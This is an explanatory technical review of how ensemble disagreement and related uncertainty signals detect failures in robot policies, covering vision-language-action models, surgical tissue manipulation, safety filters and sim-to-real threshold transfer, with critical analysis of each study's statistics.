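The ensemble detected three quarters of the grasp failures, more than logpZO did, but it missed nearly every case in which the robot or an object was in the wrong place, and nearly all the faults in the camera or the robot's movements. The strict threshold was not the main reason for these misses. When Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards that allowed false alarms in up to 5% of the successful runs, the ensemble still detected only 34% of the failures. The detection rate for action-chunk entropy rose from 29% to 54%.

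The overall score depends on the mix of failures. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by freezing the camera image, covering it with artificial blood or making the arm drift sideways. The ensemble caught 24% of these. The other 90 were the policy's own mistakes, made without interference. The ensemble caught 53% of these, compared with 58% for logpZO and 88% for the world model.

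Even among the policy's own mistakes, detection depended heavily on the type of failure. The ensemble caught 47 of 60 grasp failures but only one of 30 cases in which the ring missed the post or the shunt missed its opening. A slightly wrong position may be close enough to a normal one that all three networks still predict similar actions.

An ensemble of five might have done better than one of three. All the policies also use the same frozen network to process images. If the ensemble members share it, they differ only in how they use its output, and they may all go wrong on the same image.

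The ranking of monitors also seems to depend on who runs the test. Xu and colleagues, who invented logpZO, found it was the best signal. In the FIPER study, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 69%, against 74% for the researchers' own action-chunk entropy. Huang and colleagues got the opposite order, with 80% for logpZO and 65% for both action-chunk entropy and the ensemble, while their own world model scored 97%. Different tasks and policies could explain some of this, but researchers also know best how to tune their own methods.

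None of the three monitors in the table would be precise enough at these thresholds for a robot that rarely fails. If one run in a thousand failed, about 1.3% of the ensemble's alarms and 3.7% of the world model's would be correct. Two false alarms in 80 runs are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, and it could be between about 1% and 9%.

The test counts only alarms raised after a failure has begun, so an ensemble that raised an alarm two seconds before a bad grasp and none afterward would get no credit. For failures that both monitors detected, the ensemble's alarm came on average about 1.4 seconds after the world model's. The world model took about a second to raise an alarm once a failure began, so most of the ensemble's counted alarms probably came too late to prevent a dropped needle, though a surgeon could still stop the robot before it did anything else.

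## Does disagreement flag failures of large pretrained robot policies?

Disagreement flags some failures of large pretrained policies, and it has worked better on them than in the earlier tests on robot arms. In 152 runs on a real arm, two separately fine-tuned versions of one vision-language-action policy disagreed enough to raise an alarm in 60% of the failures and 13% of the successes. However, the researchers who ran this test had also designed the measure. In a later comparison in simulation, a signal from a single policy worked about as well with much less computation.

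### From noise to a plan

A vision-language-action policy joins a large network, pretrained on images and text, to a smaller one that generates movements. SmolVLA, the policy in most of the tests below, has 550 million parameters. It receives two camera images, a written instruction and the state of the arm. It outputs a plan of up to 50 consecutive actions, each with seven numbers for the hand's movement and rotation and for the gripper.

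Many of these policies generate the plan by flow matching. The policy starts from random numbers and turns them into a plan in about ten steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and speed at which every number in the plan should change:

new plan = current plan + 0.1 × velocity

The variable s measures progress from pure noise (s = 0) to the finished plan (s = 1). Suppose the only correct action is 10 and the random starting value is −2. The ideal velocity is then 12 throughout, and ten steps of 1.2 lead to 10. If several actions are possible, the velocity at first points towards their average, then turns towards one of them as the noise disappears.

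Pretraining several such policies from scratch would be extremely expensive, so researchers fine-tune one pretrained policy several times, though each extra copy still takes more compute. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (2026), Keller, Bloße and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours to prepare a second SmolVLA and another 35 minutes each time they updated it with new demonstrations. Some policies have more than ten times as many parameters as SmolVLA.

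Fine-tuning also makes the ensemble less varied. Its members start from the same pretrained weights, so they may share more mistakes than networks trained from different random weights.

### Comparing velocities instead of plans

The distance between the plans two policies generate can be large even when the policies are identical, because a situation may have several valid actions. For example, if both policies steer −10 degrees half of the time and 10 degrees otherwise, their independently generated plans will be 20 degrees apart in half of all cases.

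Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, avoid this by comparing the velocities. For failure detection, their measure works as follows:

1. The acting policy turns random noise into a plan as usual.
2. At four points on the way, s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the second policy receives the same half-finished plan and outputs its own velocity.
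3. The monitor squares the difference between the two velocities, weights it and adds up the results.
4. It averages this score over eight plans that start from different noise.

In symbols, with v₁ and v₂ as the two velocities and 0.2 as the spacing between the points:

velocity-field disagreement = average over plans of Σ 0.2 × s / (1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Two identical policies always score zero, no matter how many valid actions there are, because they output the same velocity for the same half-finished plan. The weight s / (1 − s) rises from 0.25 at the first of the four points to 4 at the last, so the last point contributes 62% of the score if the velocities differ equally at all four.

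The weight comes from a proof by Römer and colleagues that, for exact velocity fields, adding up the weighted differences over the whole flow gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average divergence between ensemble members is an approximate upper limit on their mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty used in the driving studies. Both steps are approximations for trained networks and a handful of points.

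Römer and colleagues first tested whether the measure identifies difficult tasks. They averaged the disagreement of two policies over the opening scenes of each of ten simulated household tasks and compared it with the task's success rate. For SmolVLA, the rank correlation between disagreement and failure was 0.71. It was 0.62 for the variance between plans that the two policies generated from the same noise, and 0.50 for the distance between independently generated plans. For FastWAM, a policy with six billion parameters, the three correlations were 0.44, 0.27 and −0.12. The order fits the argument for comparing velocities, but ten tasks is a small sample, and a task's average doesn't show which of its runs will fail.

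### Alarms in simulation and on a real arm

Römer and colleagues tested failure detection with two-member ensembles in three settings. In Push-T, a small policy trained from scratch pushed a T-shaped block in simulation, under the same conditions as in training. SmolVLA controlled the arm in the other two settings. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout and other features of simulated household tasks. In the third setting, a real arm had to place a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on others, or put a Lego brick into a drawer and close it, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. The policies succeeded in 20% of the test runs in Push-T, 49% in LIBERO-Plus and 56% on the real arm.

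The researchers set the thresholds on 10 to 20 successful runs per task under ordinary conditions, aiming for false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. The other monitors in the table are the single-policy signals from the earlier manipulation studies. Each cell shows recall, then the false alarm rate, both as percentages counted over whole runs.

| Monitor | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm | Average balanced accuracy |
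|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 38 / 11 | 92 / 34 | 60 / 13 | 72% |
| logpZO | 19 / 13 | 99 / 63 | 90 / 51 | 64% |
| RND on observations | 15 / 14 | 99 / 65 | 98 / 60 | 62% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 23 / 14 | 75 / 25 | 22 / 15 | 61% |
| STAC | 13 / 3 | 65 / 25 | 4 / 17 | 56% |

On the real arm, logpZO and RND, which detect unfamiliar observations, caught nearly every failure but also flagged at least half of the successes, because every test run had strange objects in view. Disagreement flagged far fewer successes. This is good evidence that disagreement responds to more than a changed scene, since the scene had the same kind of changes in both successes and failures.

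Differences in run length don't explain the result either, at least on LIBERO-Plus and the real arm. If every success were as short as the shortest run in the test and every failure as long as the longest, random alarms as frequent as those in the successful runs would catch 79% of the failures on LIBERO-Plus and 35% on the real arm. Disagreement caught 92% and 60%. On Push-T, random alarms would catch 50% under the same assumptions, more than the 38% that disagreement caught. A score that simply rises during a run could still pass this check.

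Disagreement's lead over the other monitors is least certain on the real arm, where its balanced accuracy was 73% and logpZO's was 70%. With 67 failures and 85 successes in the test, chance alone could move a score by about seven points in either direction. The published error margins leave this out, because they reflect only the choice of successful runs for setting the threshold. Disagreement caught 86% of the failures when the arm had to place the bowl, but only 30% in the drawer task, where logpZO did clearly better.

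Disagreement raised alarms late. On the real arm, its average correct alarm came after 51% of the duration of the task's longest run, compared with 14% for logpZO. Römer and colleagues also report a score that gives more credit for earlier alarms, on which logpZO got 64% and disagreement 58% on the real arm. They did not mark when each failure began, so their results can't show how many of these alarms left time to act.

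The researchers did not test the ordinary variance of the two policies' plans as an alarm, so the better scores may come from having a second policy rather than from comparing velocities. They also tested RND and action-chunk entropy only separately, although FIPER, an earlier method from the same group, combines them.

If one run in a thousand failed, only about one alarm in 220 would be correct at the real arm's recall and false alarm rate. Using four policies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real arm from 73% to 78%, but choosing and checking an action then took 2.5 times as long as running the policy alone, up from 1.5 times. With two policies, using only the last of the four comparison points and a single plan cut the extra time from 89 to 32 milliseconds and lowered accuracy to 70%. That is fast enough for a robot that plans many actions at once, so the main burden of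 a small ensemble is training and storing the second policy.

### Can a single policy replace the ensemble?

Keller and colleagues asked whether the second policy is needed at all. Their monitor compares the current observation with observations from the training demonstrations, using the internal signals that the policy computes anyway. The formula comes from Gaussian processes:

uncertainty = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

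Here z is the internal signal for the current observation, and Z contains the signals for the demonstrations. The function k gives the similarity between two signals, from 0 to 1, K contains the similarities between the demonstrations themselves, and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration and a negligible λ, the formula reduces to 1 − k². The uncertainty is 0 for an identical observation, 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for a completely unfamiliar observation. The method requires no retraining and doesn't change the robot's actions.

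Keller and colleagues built two versions of this monitor, one using signals from the vision-language network and the other using signals from the network that generates the actions. They compared both with an ensemble score, the velocity-field disagreement between two SmolVLA policies. All tests were in simulation, and the monitors scored the scene before the robot moved. The AUROC values below measure how well each score separates failures from successes within the same task.

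| Monitor | Policies | AUROC, standard scenes | AUROC, altered scenes | Time to score 500 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language signals | 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.8 minutes |
| Action signals | 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 8.9 minutes |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 38.8 minutes |

The single policy did at least as well as the ensemble. In altered scenes, the action signals outperformed disagreement by a small margin that was unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.02 to 0.05). The vision-language signals did about as well as disagreement and took a fiftieth of the time.

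In standard scenes, none of the three did much better than guessing. One reason is that the outcome was partly random. After some rounds of training, 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs of the same policy from the same starting position, which no score of the opening scene could predict. A monitor that updates its score during the run could do better, but the study did not test whether any of its scores rise before a failure.

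The study also casts doubt on the correlation between disagreement and task difficulty. Keller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75, similar to that of Römer and colleagues, but counting how many demonstrations the policy had seen of each task gave 0.82. Disagreement mostly indicated which tasks were missing from the training data. That is useful for a robot in a new place, where no such count exists, but it is much easier than predicting which attempt at a familiar task will fail. This weakness doesn't affect the alarm tests of Römer and colleagues, who set thresholds and calculated error rates separately for each task.

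Failures are easier to predict when the scene has been altered, because a monitor can do well by recognising the damaging changes. Some changes, such as a blacked-out wrist camera, made the policy fail every time, while others, such as mild image noise, did no visible harm. When disagreement was used to tell altered scenes from normal ones, its AUROC was 0.97 if the instruction named objects missing from the scene, but only 0.62 if the robot's reported hand position was wrong by three centimetres.

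Keller and colleagues then used the scores to choose the most uncertain cases before a run started and hand them to a stronger policy, which had trained on the same kinds of altered scenes. The action signals scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is a random choice of cases and 1 is the best possible choice in hindsight. Disagreement and the vision-language signals each scored 0.40.

Whether a handoff helped also depended on the policy that took over. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of runs and the original in none. When an object blocked the camera's view of the target, the stronger policy's success rate was nine percentage points lower than the original's, so even a justified alarm would have led to a worse result.

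### Different models or different samples?

Like a diffusion policy, a flow-matching policy can produce several plans for the same scene from different noise. Because all the plans come from one set of weights, their spread is not ensemble disagreement, though the two are easy to confuse. It shows only the range of actions that are plausible under that one policy. A policy that has learned the wrong thing can produce almost the same wrong plan every time.

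Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the two kinds of spread directly. To obtain different models without training any, they made small random changes to the weights of one policy:

changed weights = original weights + (σ / √d) × A Bᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the strength of the change. Four altered copies and the original start from the same noise, so their plans differ only because their weights differ. The warning score is the variance of the five plans. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the variance of five plans that the unchanged policy generated from different noise.

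They tested both on π0.5, a large flow-matching policy, in 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, new surroundings or objects that looked different. They also did 50 runs on a real arm with a black cup, after training the policy on a green one.

| Monitor | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real arm | Balanced accuracy, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between altered models | 0.866 | 76.0% | 0.862 | 82.5% |
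| Variance between samples | 0.814 | 71.2% | 0.803 | 80.0% |
| Action-chunk entropy of samples | 0.843 | 70.6% | 0.716 | 72.5% |
| RND | 0.736 | 63.0% | 0.948 | 90.8% |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.625 | 56.8% | 0.822 | 73.3% |

Altering the model's weights gave a higher AUROC than sampling in all 12 groups of simulated tasks. The advantage was largest in a group with moved objects, where sampling did no better than chance (0.484) and altering the weights reached 0.640. Both methods used the same formula and number of plans, so the gain must come from varying the weights instead of the noise. In one failure that the altered models flagged in advance, the arm put a bowl where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved.

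The measure of spread also matters. Action-chunk entropy uses samples from a single model, yet it beat the altered models in six of the 12 groups. This fits the earlier example, in which entropy captured the scatter in a set of plans and variance understated it. The study did not calculate entropy for the altered models' plans, although doing so might have combined both advantages.

On the real arm, the altered models beat sampling in balanced accuracy by a margin equivalent to catching one more failure out of 20. RND was clearly better than both, perhaps because there was only one task and one kind of change. Failing runs may also have scored higher because they were longer, since a run on the real arm counted as a failure if it ran out of time, and each run's score was its highest value at any point. This affects every monitor in the table, so the comparisons between them are more reliable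 than the scores themselves.

Lee and Har did not compare their method with an ensemble of separately trained policies. The closest evidence comes from Römer and colleagues, who replaced their second policy with a copy of the first whose weights they had changed at random. Balanced accuracy on the real arm was 68% with the altered copy and 70% with a separately trained second policy under the same fast settings, a difference smaller than the margin of error. They also tried many strengths of random change, apparently on the same runs, which would favour the altered copy.

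### The bend in a single flow

The cheapest proposal needs only the plan that the policy is already generating. If only one action is possible, the ideal path from noise to plan is a straight line at constant speed. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, therefore measure how much the velocity changes from step to step:

bend = number of steps × sum of the changes in velocity / sum of the velocities

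The calculation uses the magnitude of each change and each velocity. In a flow of four steps, velocities of 5, 5, 5 and 5 give a bend of 0. Velocities of 1, 3, 6 and 10 cover the same total distance of 20, but the changes between them add up to 9, so the bend is 4 × 9 / 20 = 1.8.

Rao and colleagues checked this measure against the spread of plans sampled from the same policy. Across four large policies and three simulated task sets, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. The correlation improved when they used only the first part of the flow, but the best cut-off differed for each policy and task set.

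This makes the bend a substitute for sampling, which differs from disagreement between models. A path also bends when the policy has to choose between two good actions. Rao and colleagues show this for π0.5 when the gripper is about to close on a mug and the policy must decide exactly when to close it. A monitor based on the bend could therefore raise false alarms during normal grasps. The researchers report that it detected failures as well as or better than monitors that need resampling or extra training. Their description of those other monitors doesn't mention an ensemble, so the result doesn't show that the bend works better than one.

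### What could labelled failures add?

Most of the monitors above learn only from demonstrations or successful runs. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, instead trains a small classifier on a policy's internal signals, using runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. Römer and colleagues write that SAFE showed these signals separate successes from failures across different tasks. This suggests that a detector might not need new examples of failure for every task.

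They nevertheless left SAFE out of their comparison, because failures on real robots are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect. Lee and Har did the same, adding that the recorded failures may not include the kinds that occur later under new conditions. Neither study can show how much accuracy a robot's owner loses by not collecting failures. A classifier also needs a threshold that still works on new runs. The classifier that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues trained on a policy's internal signals raised far more false alarms than intended.

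Methods meant to work without training can also depend on labelled failures. Lee and Har used 30 labelled runs on the real arm, ten of them failures, to help choose the strength of their random weight changes. The AUROC on those runs was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1 but 0.40, worse than guessing, at 0.3. The best strength in simulation had been 0.6, which would probably have made the alarm useless on the real robot.

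## How accurate are handoffs on real robots, and do thresholds set elsewhere still hold?

On a real surgical robot, an alarm based on ensemble disagreement preceded 19 of 21 failures, and 19 of its 23 alarms were correct. However, about half of the trials ended in failure, and on a robot that rarely fails, most alarms would be false. The thresholds still worked on a second kind of tissue, but one of them triggered far too many alarms on a new task. The researchers had set the thresholds on the real robot, so the test doesn't show whether a threshold set in a simulator would have worked.

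### Pulling tissue into shape

Thompson and colleagues used a research version of the da Vinci robot to pull pieces of chicken and bovine tissue into a required shape. Their policy, DeformerNet, receives point clouds of the current and goal shapes from a depth camera, and the point where the gripper holds the tissue. It outputs the movement and rotation that should turn the current shape into the goal shape. The robot moves, the camera records the new shape, and the cycle repeats until the predicted movement is almost zero.

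Five networks trained entirely in simulation, on the same 11,566 examples but from different random starting weights. A simulated gripper pulled a soft box in random directions, and each network learned to work out the movement from the box's shapes before and after. To make sure the goals on the real robot were achievable, the researchers first pulled the tissue into shape by remote control. They then put it back and gave the ensemble the recorded shape as its goal.

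The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken when the grasp was good and the goal was simple. Thompson and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, but the policy failed all ten of its familiar trials with dropout switched on, so they ran the handoff tests with the ensemble alone.

### Raw variance and its change

The researchers then collected 30 trials on chicken, some familiar and some not, to find a warning signal. They expected the variance of the five predicted movements to be higher in trials that would fail, but it was about the same in both groups. The change in variance after the first movement worked much better:

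change = variance after the first movement − variance before it

After the first movement, the variance tended to fall sharply in successful trials but fell less in failing ones. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the scores of successful and failing trials, which is zero if the two groups have the same distribution.

| Signal | Position | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw variance | 0.357 | 0.507 |
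| Change after the first movement | 3.107 | 4.078 |

If both groups formed bell curves of equal width, the divergence would be half the square of the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. For position, that distance would be 0.8 standard deviations with the raw variance and 2.5 with the change.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the change, because Thompson and colleagues calculated them on the same 30 trials that led them to prefer it. Rotation had the higher divergence, yet it misclassified ten of the 40 later test trials, compared with six for position. The researchers did not report results for the raw variance on those 40 trials.

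The difference may arise because raw variance depends on the size of the predicted movements. Suppose five networks predict movements of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 millimetres, which gives a variance of 8. If the first movement goes well and 10 millimetres remain, predictions of 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 would have the same relative spread but a variance of only 0.5. If the tissue slips and 40 millimetres still remain, the variance stays at 8. The change in variance then reflects progress towards the goal, even though the networks' relative uncertainty is the same. A monitor that only checked how much the predicted movement had shrunk might do just as well, but Thompson and colleagues did not test one.

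This could also help explain why an ensemble alarm based on the same method missed most of the failures in the surgical test by Huang and colleagues. Their policies imitated demonstrations, and such policies usually output only the next short stretch of movement, which does not have to shrink as the robot approaches its goal.

Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, recorded a similar pattern on a seven-joint Franka arm, using an ensemble also trained in simulation. The ensemble's members disagreed strongly at the start of each movement, which the researchers attribute to the many paths open to the arm. On three familiar targets, disagreement dropped quickly once the arm began to move. On three unfamiliar targets it stayed higher, and a policy acting alone failed on all three. An alarm based on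 raw variance would have to ignore the start of every movement. But these results cover six targets, and the policy that failed was trained separately from the ensemble.

### The 40 test trials

Thompson and colleagues set the thresholds at −0.310 for position and −0.487 for rotation, so the alarm went off if the position variance fell by less than 0.310. They tested these thresholds in 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on bovine tissue. When the alarm went off, a person finished the task by remote control.

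| Signal | Failures with an alarm | Failures without | Successes with an alarm | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Either one | 20 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Here "failure" means that the robot would have failed without help. The paper's pictures show the same manipulation with a person taking over and with the robot finishing alone, so the researchers observed at least some of these outcomes directly. They do not explain how they determined the other outcomes.

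For the position signal:

precision = 19 / (19 + 4) = 83%

recall = 19 / (19 + 2) = 90%

false alarm rate = 4 / (4 + 15) = 21%

If only 5% of trials failed, instead of 52.5%, the precision would be:

precision = 0.05 × 0.905 / (0.05 × 0.905 + 0.95 × 0.211) = 18%

More than four of every five alarms would then be false. If one trial in a thousand failed, only about one alarm in 230 would be correct. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 70% to 99% for recall and from 6% to 46% for the false alarm rate.

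Handoffs raised the success rate from 47.5% to 95%, but a person finished 23 of the 40 trials. The robot completed 15 alone and failed in the other two without raising an alarm. Handing over 23 trials at random would have given a success rate of about 78%, assuming the person always succeeded. The researchers write that the robot could still work autonomously in 78.9% of trials, but that figure covers only the 19 trials it was able to complete alone, of which it finished 15 without help. It worked without help in 17 of all 40 trials.

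Whether to use one signal or both depends on what a false alarm costs. Thompson and colleagues reason that an unnecessary request could distract a surgeon and cause a failure elsewhere. If p is the chance of that happening, the expected number of failures in the 40 trials is:

position alone: 2 + 4p

either signal: 1 + 9p

Using both signals is therefore better only if p is below 20%. If 5% of trials failed, far more successful trials could have false alarms, so p would have to be below about 1%. At that failure rate, the second signal is hard to justify unless interruptions do almost no harm.

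### Does the alarm detect failure or unfamiliarity?

Before the handoff tests, Thompson and colleagues ran 15 deliberately unfamiliar trials. In some, the gripper held the tissue at a bad point. In others, the tissue had an unusual shape, or the goal required several kinds of movement in sequence, such as lifting an edge and folding it over. The ensemble failed in 14 of the 15 trials and succeeded in one, which involved an unusual shape.

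When the 20 familiar trials are included, failure and unfamiliarity overlap almost completely. Knowing only which trials were deliberately unfamiliar would have been enough to predict the outcome of 34 of the 35. The paper does not report how many of the 40 test trials were unfamiliar, or how the alarm performed on those alone.

The raw variance is some evidence that the alarm detects more than unfamiliarity. If the signal only reflected an unusual input, the networks should already have disagreed more before the robot moved, but that variance hardly distinguished the two groups. The useful signal appeared only after the first movement, when a bad grasp or a goal that requires folding would show up as a lack of progress. The signal is therefore more relevant to failure but less clearly a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A person can also step in only after the robot has pulled the tissue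 once.

### New tissue and a new task

The researchers reused the thresholds set on chicken tissue for bovine tissue and for a two-arm task, in which a person controlled the left arm remotely while the ensemble controlled the right.

| Test | Position: failures caught | Position: false alarms | Rotation: failures caught | Rotation: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 10 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
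| Bovine tissue | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Two arms | 1 of 1 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 9 |

Both thresholds held on bovine tissue. The results were slightly better than on chicken, but with so few trials the difference could be chance. The policy observes only the tissue's shape, so changing the animal may have little effect on its performance.

On the two-armed task, the position alarm went off seven times in ten trials, but only one handoff was necessary, so its precision fell to 14%. Part of the drop came from the smaller share of trials that failed. With one failure in ten trials, the earlier recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of 32%. The rest came from the false alarm rate, which rose from 21% to 67%. The rotation alarm, which had been the less accurate of the two with one arm, made no mistakes here. However, a single failure gives almost no information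 about recall.

The false alarms could be happening because the alarm goes off unless the position variance falls by at least 0.310. Variance can't fall below zero, so a trial that starts below 0.310 sets off the alarm no matter how well it goes. This would happen if the task required smaller movements or if the networks agreed well from the start. Thompson and colleagues do not report the starting variances for this task. A threshold on the relative change, such as a fall of at least half, would avoid the problem, but they did not try one. They conclude that the position threshold needs recalibrating for the new task. That would require new trials with known outcomes, and few would be failures if the robot usually succeeds.

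### Blending two controllers

Rana and colleagues avoided an alarm threshold by blending the ensemble's action with that of a hand-written controller:

blended action = (policy action × controller variance + controller action × policy variance) / (policy variance + controller variance)

If the controller's variance is 0.04 and the policy's is 0.01, the policy gets 80% of the weight. If the policy's variance rises to 0.36, its weight falls to 10%. Control therefore shifts gradually to the controller as disagreement grows. The policy's variance includes both disagreement between the networks and the random variation built into each network's own actions.

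On the Franka arm, the blend reached the target in 98.2% of attempts, the same as the hand-written controller, compared with 78.6% for the policy alone. The blend also kept the arm in postures that let it move more freely than the controller did. The researchers also sent a wheeled robot along two routes through a cluttered office. The policy alone collided on both. The blend completed them in 135 and 117 seconds, about half the controller's 274 and 277. Disagreement was high at a place where the policy alone had collided, but one such place isn't enough to estimate recall.

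Rana and colleagues' method still requires engineers to choose a minimum variance for the hand-written controller, and a lower minimum gives that controller more weight. If disagreement is higher on the real robot than in simulation, the controller also gains weight, even where the policy would have done well. The robot then becomes slower or less agile, but no false alarm appears in the log.

### Disagreement about what happens next

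Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured disagreement about the result of an action. Their monitor can therefore check commands from any source, including a person. They tested it on a Franka arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The safety filter works as follows:

1. A world model, trained on recordings of the robot, compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers called a latent state.
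2. Five small networks predict the next latent state that the proposed action would lead to.
3. The disagreement score compares entropies in the same way as mutual information, so noise that all five networks expect does not raise it.
4. If the score is too high, or if a separate safety estimate indicates that the tower will fall, the filter replaces the action with a safer one.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold using 30 separate runs of the real robot. For each run, they found the score that 90% of its steps stayed below, then used the 28th lowest of these 30 scores as the threshold. In about nine of ten new runs under the same conditions, at most 10% of the steps should exceed it. If each camera image counts as a step, that allows up to 1.5 steps a second above the threshold on average. This is too often for a person to take over, though a filter can replace a single action and carry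 on.

To test the filter, the researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with the filter, compared with 82% with a similar filter that ignored disagreement. The filter that used disagreement also intervened more often, in 19% of steps compared with 8%.

This is a large difference, but all 50 sequences had ended in failure, so the test gives no false alarm rate. The replay also makes it easier to avoid a collapse, because once the filter changes an action, the remaining commands no longer match the arm's position and the gripper may miss the blocks. The researchers do not report how often the replayed runs completed the task.

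Their simulated tests show that such a filter can have drawbacks. An arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Plain variance of the predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Entropy-based disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

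Plain variance prevented slightly more failures than the entropy-based score, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this to noise in the predictions, which plain variance does not separate from lack of knowledge. Even the better filter replaced more than a third of all actions, so a person receiving that many handoffs would be operating the robot much of the time.

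The researchers did not test the Jenga threshold on a new task. In examples where the target block was a different colour, the score stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. Larger visual changes pushed the score above the threshold even for the safer action, and the robot stopped. The researchers give no counts for these examples. They kept the arrangement of the blocks fixed, and state that if the arrangement is entirely different, the filter can detect that the tower is unfamiliar but can't reliably protect it.

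### When is a simulated policy ready for a real robot?

Disagreement can also inform the earlier decision of when to stop training in simulation. In *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies*, Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues (2022) trained policies to smooth a crumpled cloth. They worried that too little training would make the robot unreliable and too much would fit the policy to quirks of the simulator.

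In each round of training, they added ten simulated demonstrations and measured the variance of five policies on 200 held-out demonstrations. One rule stopped training when the variance came close to its lowest level, and another when the variance had almost stopped changing. For comparison, they applied similar rules to the policy's performance in simulation. They then ran each resulting policy four times on a real robot, each time starting with about half of the cloth's area visible.

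| Stopping rule | Training rounds | Final coverage on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, level | 111 | 93.7% |
| Disagreement, rate of change | 117 | 87.2% |
| Simulated performance, level | 171 | 87.5% |
| Simulated performance, rate of change | 153 | 86.8% |
| No early stop | 200 | 88.0% |

The results support the claim that about 110 rounds of training were enough, which is narrower than Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that their stopping rules correspond well with real performance. Coverage was similar for four of the five policies, and with only four runs each, the fifth's higher score could be due to chance. If any policy trained for 111 to 200 rounds would have done about as well, almost any rule that stopped training in this range would look successful.

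Stopping at round 111 takes 1,110 demonstrations instead of the 2,000 in the full training, but it doesn't save computation, because training five policies for 111 rounds takes more than training one for 200. The level rule also requires knowing the lowest variance in advance, so someone has to complete a longer training run first.

The researchers measured disagreement only on simulated images, so low disagreement shows that the five policies have learned similar responses to the simulator. They might still disagree about a real cloth, or agree on a response that doesn't work.

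### How the gap between simulation and reality affects disagreement

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends separately measuring three differences between a simulator and a real robot: what the sensors record (the observation gap), how objects move (the dynamics gap), and how the robot carries out commands (the actuation gap). These gaps can affect a disagreement alarm in opposite ways.

An observation gap can raise disagreement everywhere. Suppose scores in successful simulated runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 1.47 then gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If the real camera makes every image slightly unfamiliar and adds 0.3 to every score, the false alarm rate rises to 20%. If the scores of failing runs rise by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. A few successful runs on the real robot can reveal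 the shift. The small physical cars described earlier had such a gap, and its size differed between networks on the same track.

Some of the methods above reduce the problem. Thompson and colleagues gave the networks only the shape of the tissue, which removes differences in colour and lighting. They also subtracted the variance before the first movement from the variance after it, so a constant increase cancels out. But if the gap doubles every variance, it also doubles this difference, and the threshold no longer fits. Sharma and colleagues converted their simulated and real images to blurred greyscale to make them look alike.

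A dynamics gap can leave disagreement unchanged because the networks' outputs depend only on their inputs. If two pieces of tissue look the same but one is twice as stiff, each of the five networks makes the same prediction for both, so the variance is the same even if the movement works on one and fails on the other. The difference in stiffness can affect the variance only after the robot has moved and the tissue has responded. This is another reason a change in variance may be more informative than its starting value.

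Disagreement can still detect altered physics in this indirect way. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical parameters in some simulated tasks and corrupted the images in others. Of the three uncertainty methods they tested, ensembles detected the changes best. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) says disagreement often rises when the dynamics change, but cautions that it is not a complete measure of anomalies. Both studies are about detecting changed conditions rather than failures.

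Disagreement also becomes a less reliable guide to the size of an error as conditions move away from the training data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared the disagreement of five world models with their actual prediction errors on a simulated running robot. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the robot's actions came from a trained policy, but 0.03, no better than chance, when they were random. In two other types of world model, tested over a range of conditions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42, so the loss is not the same for every model. If a real robot's physics differ enough to take it into states that the simulator never produced, its disagreement scores could stop tracking its errors in the same way.

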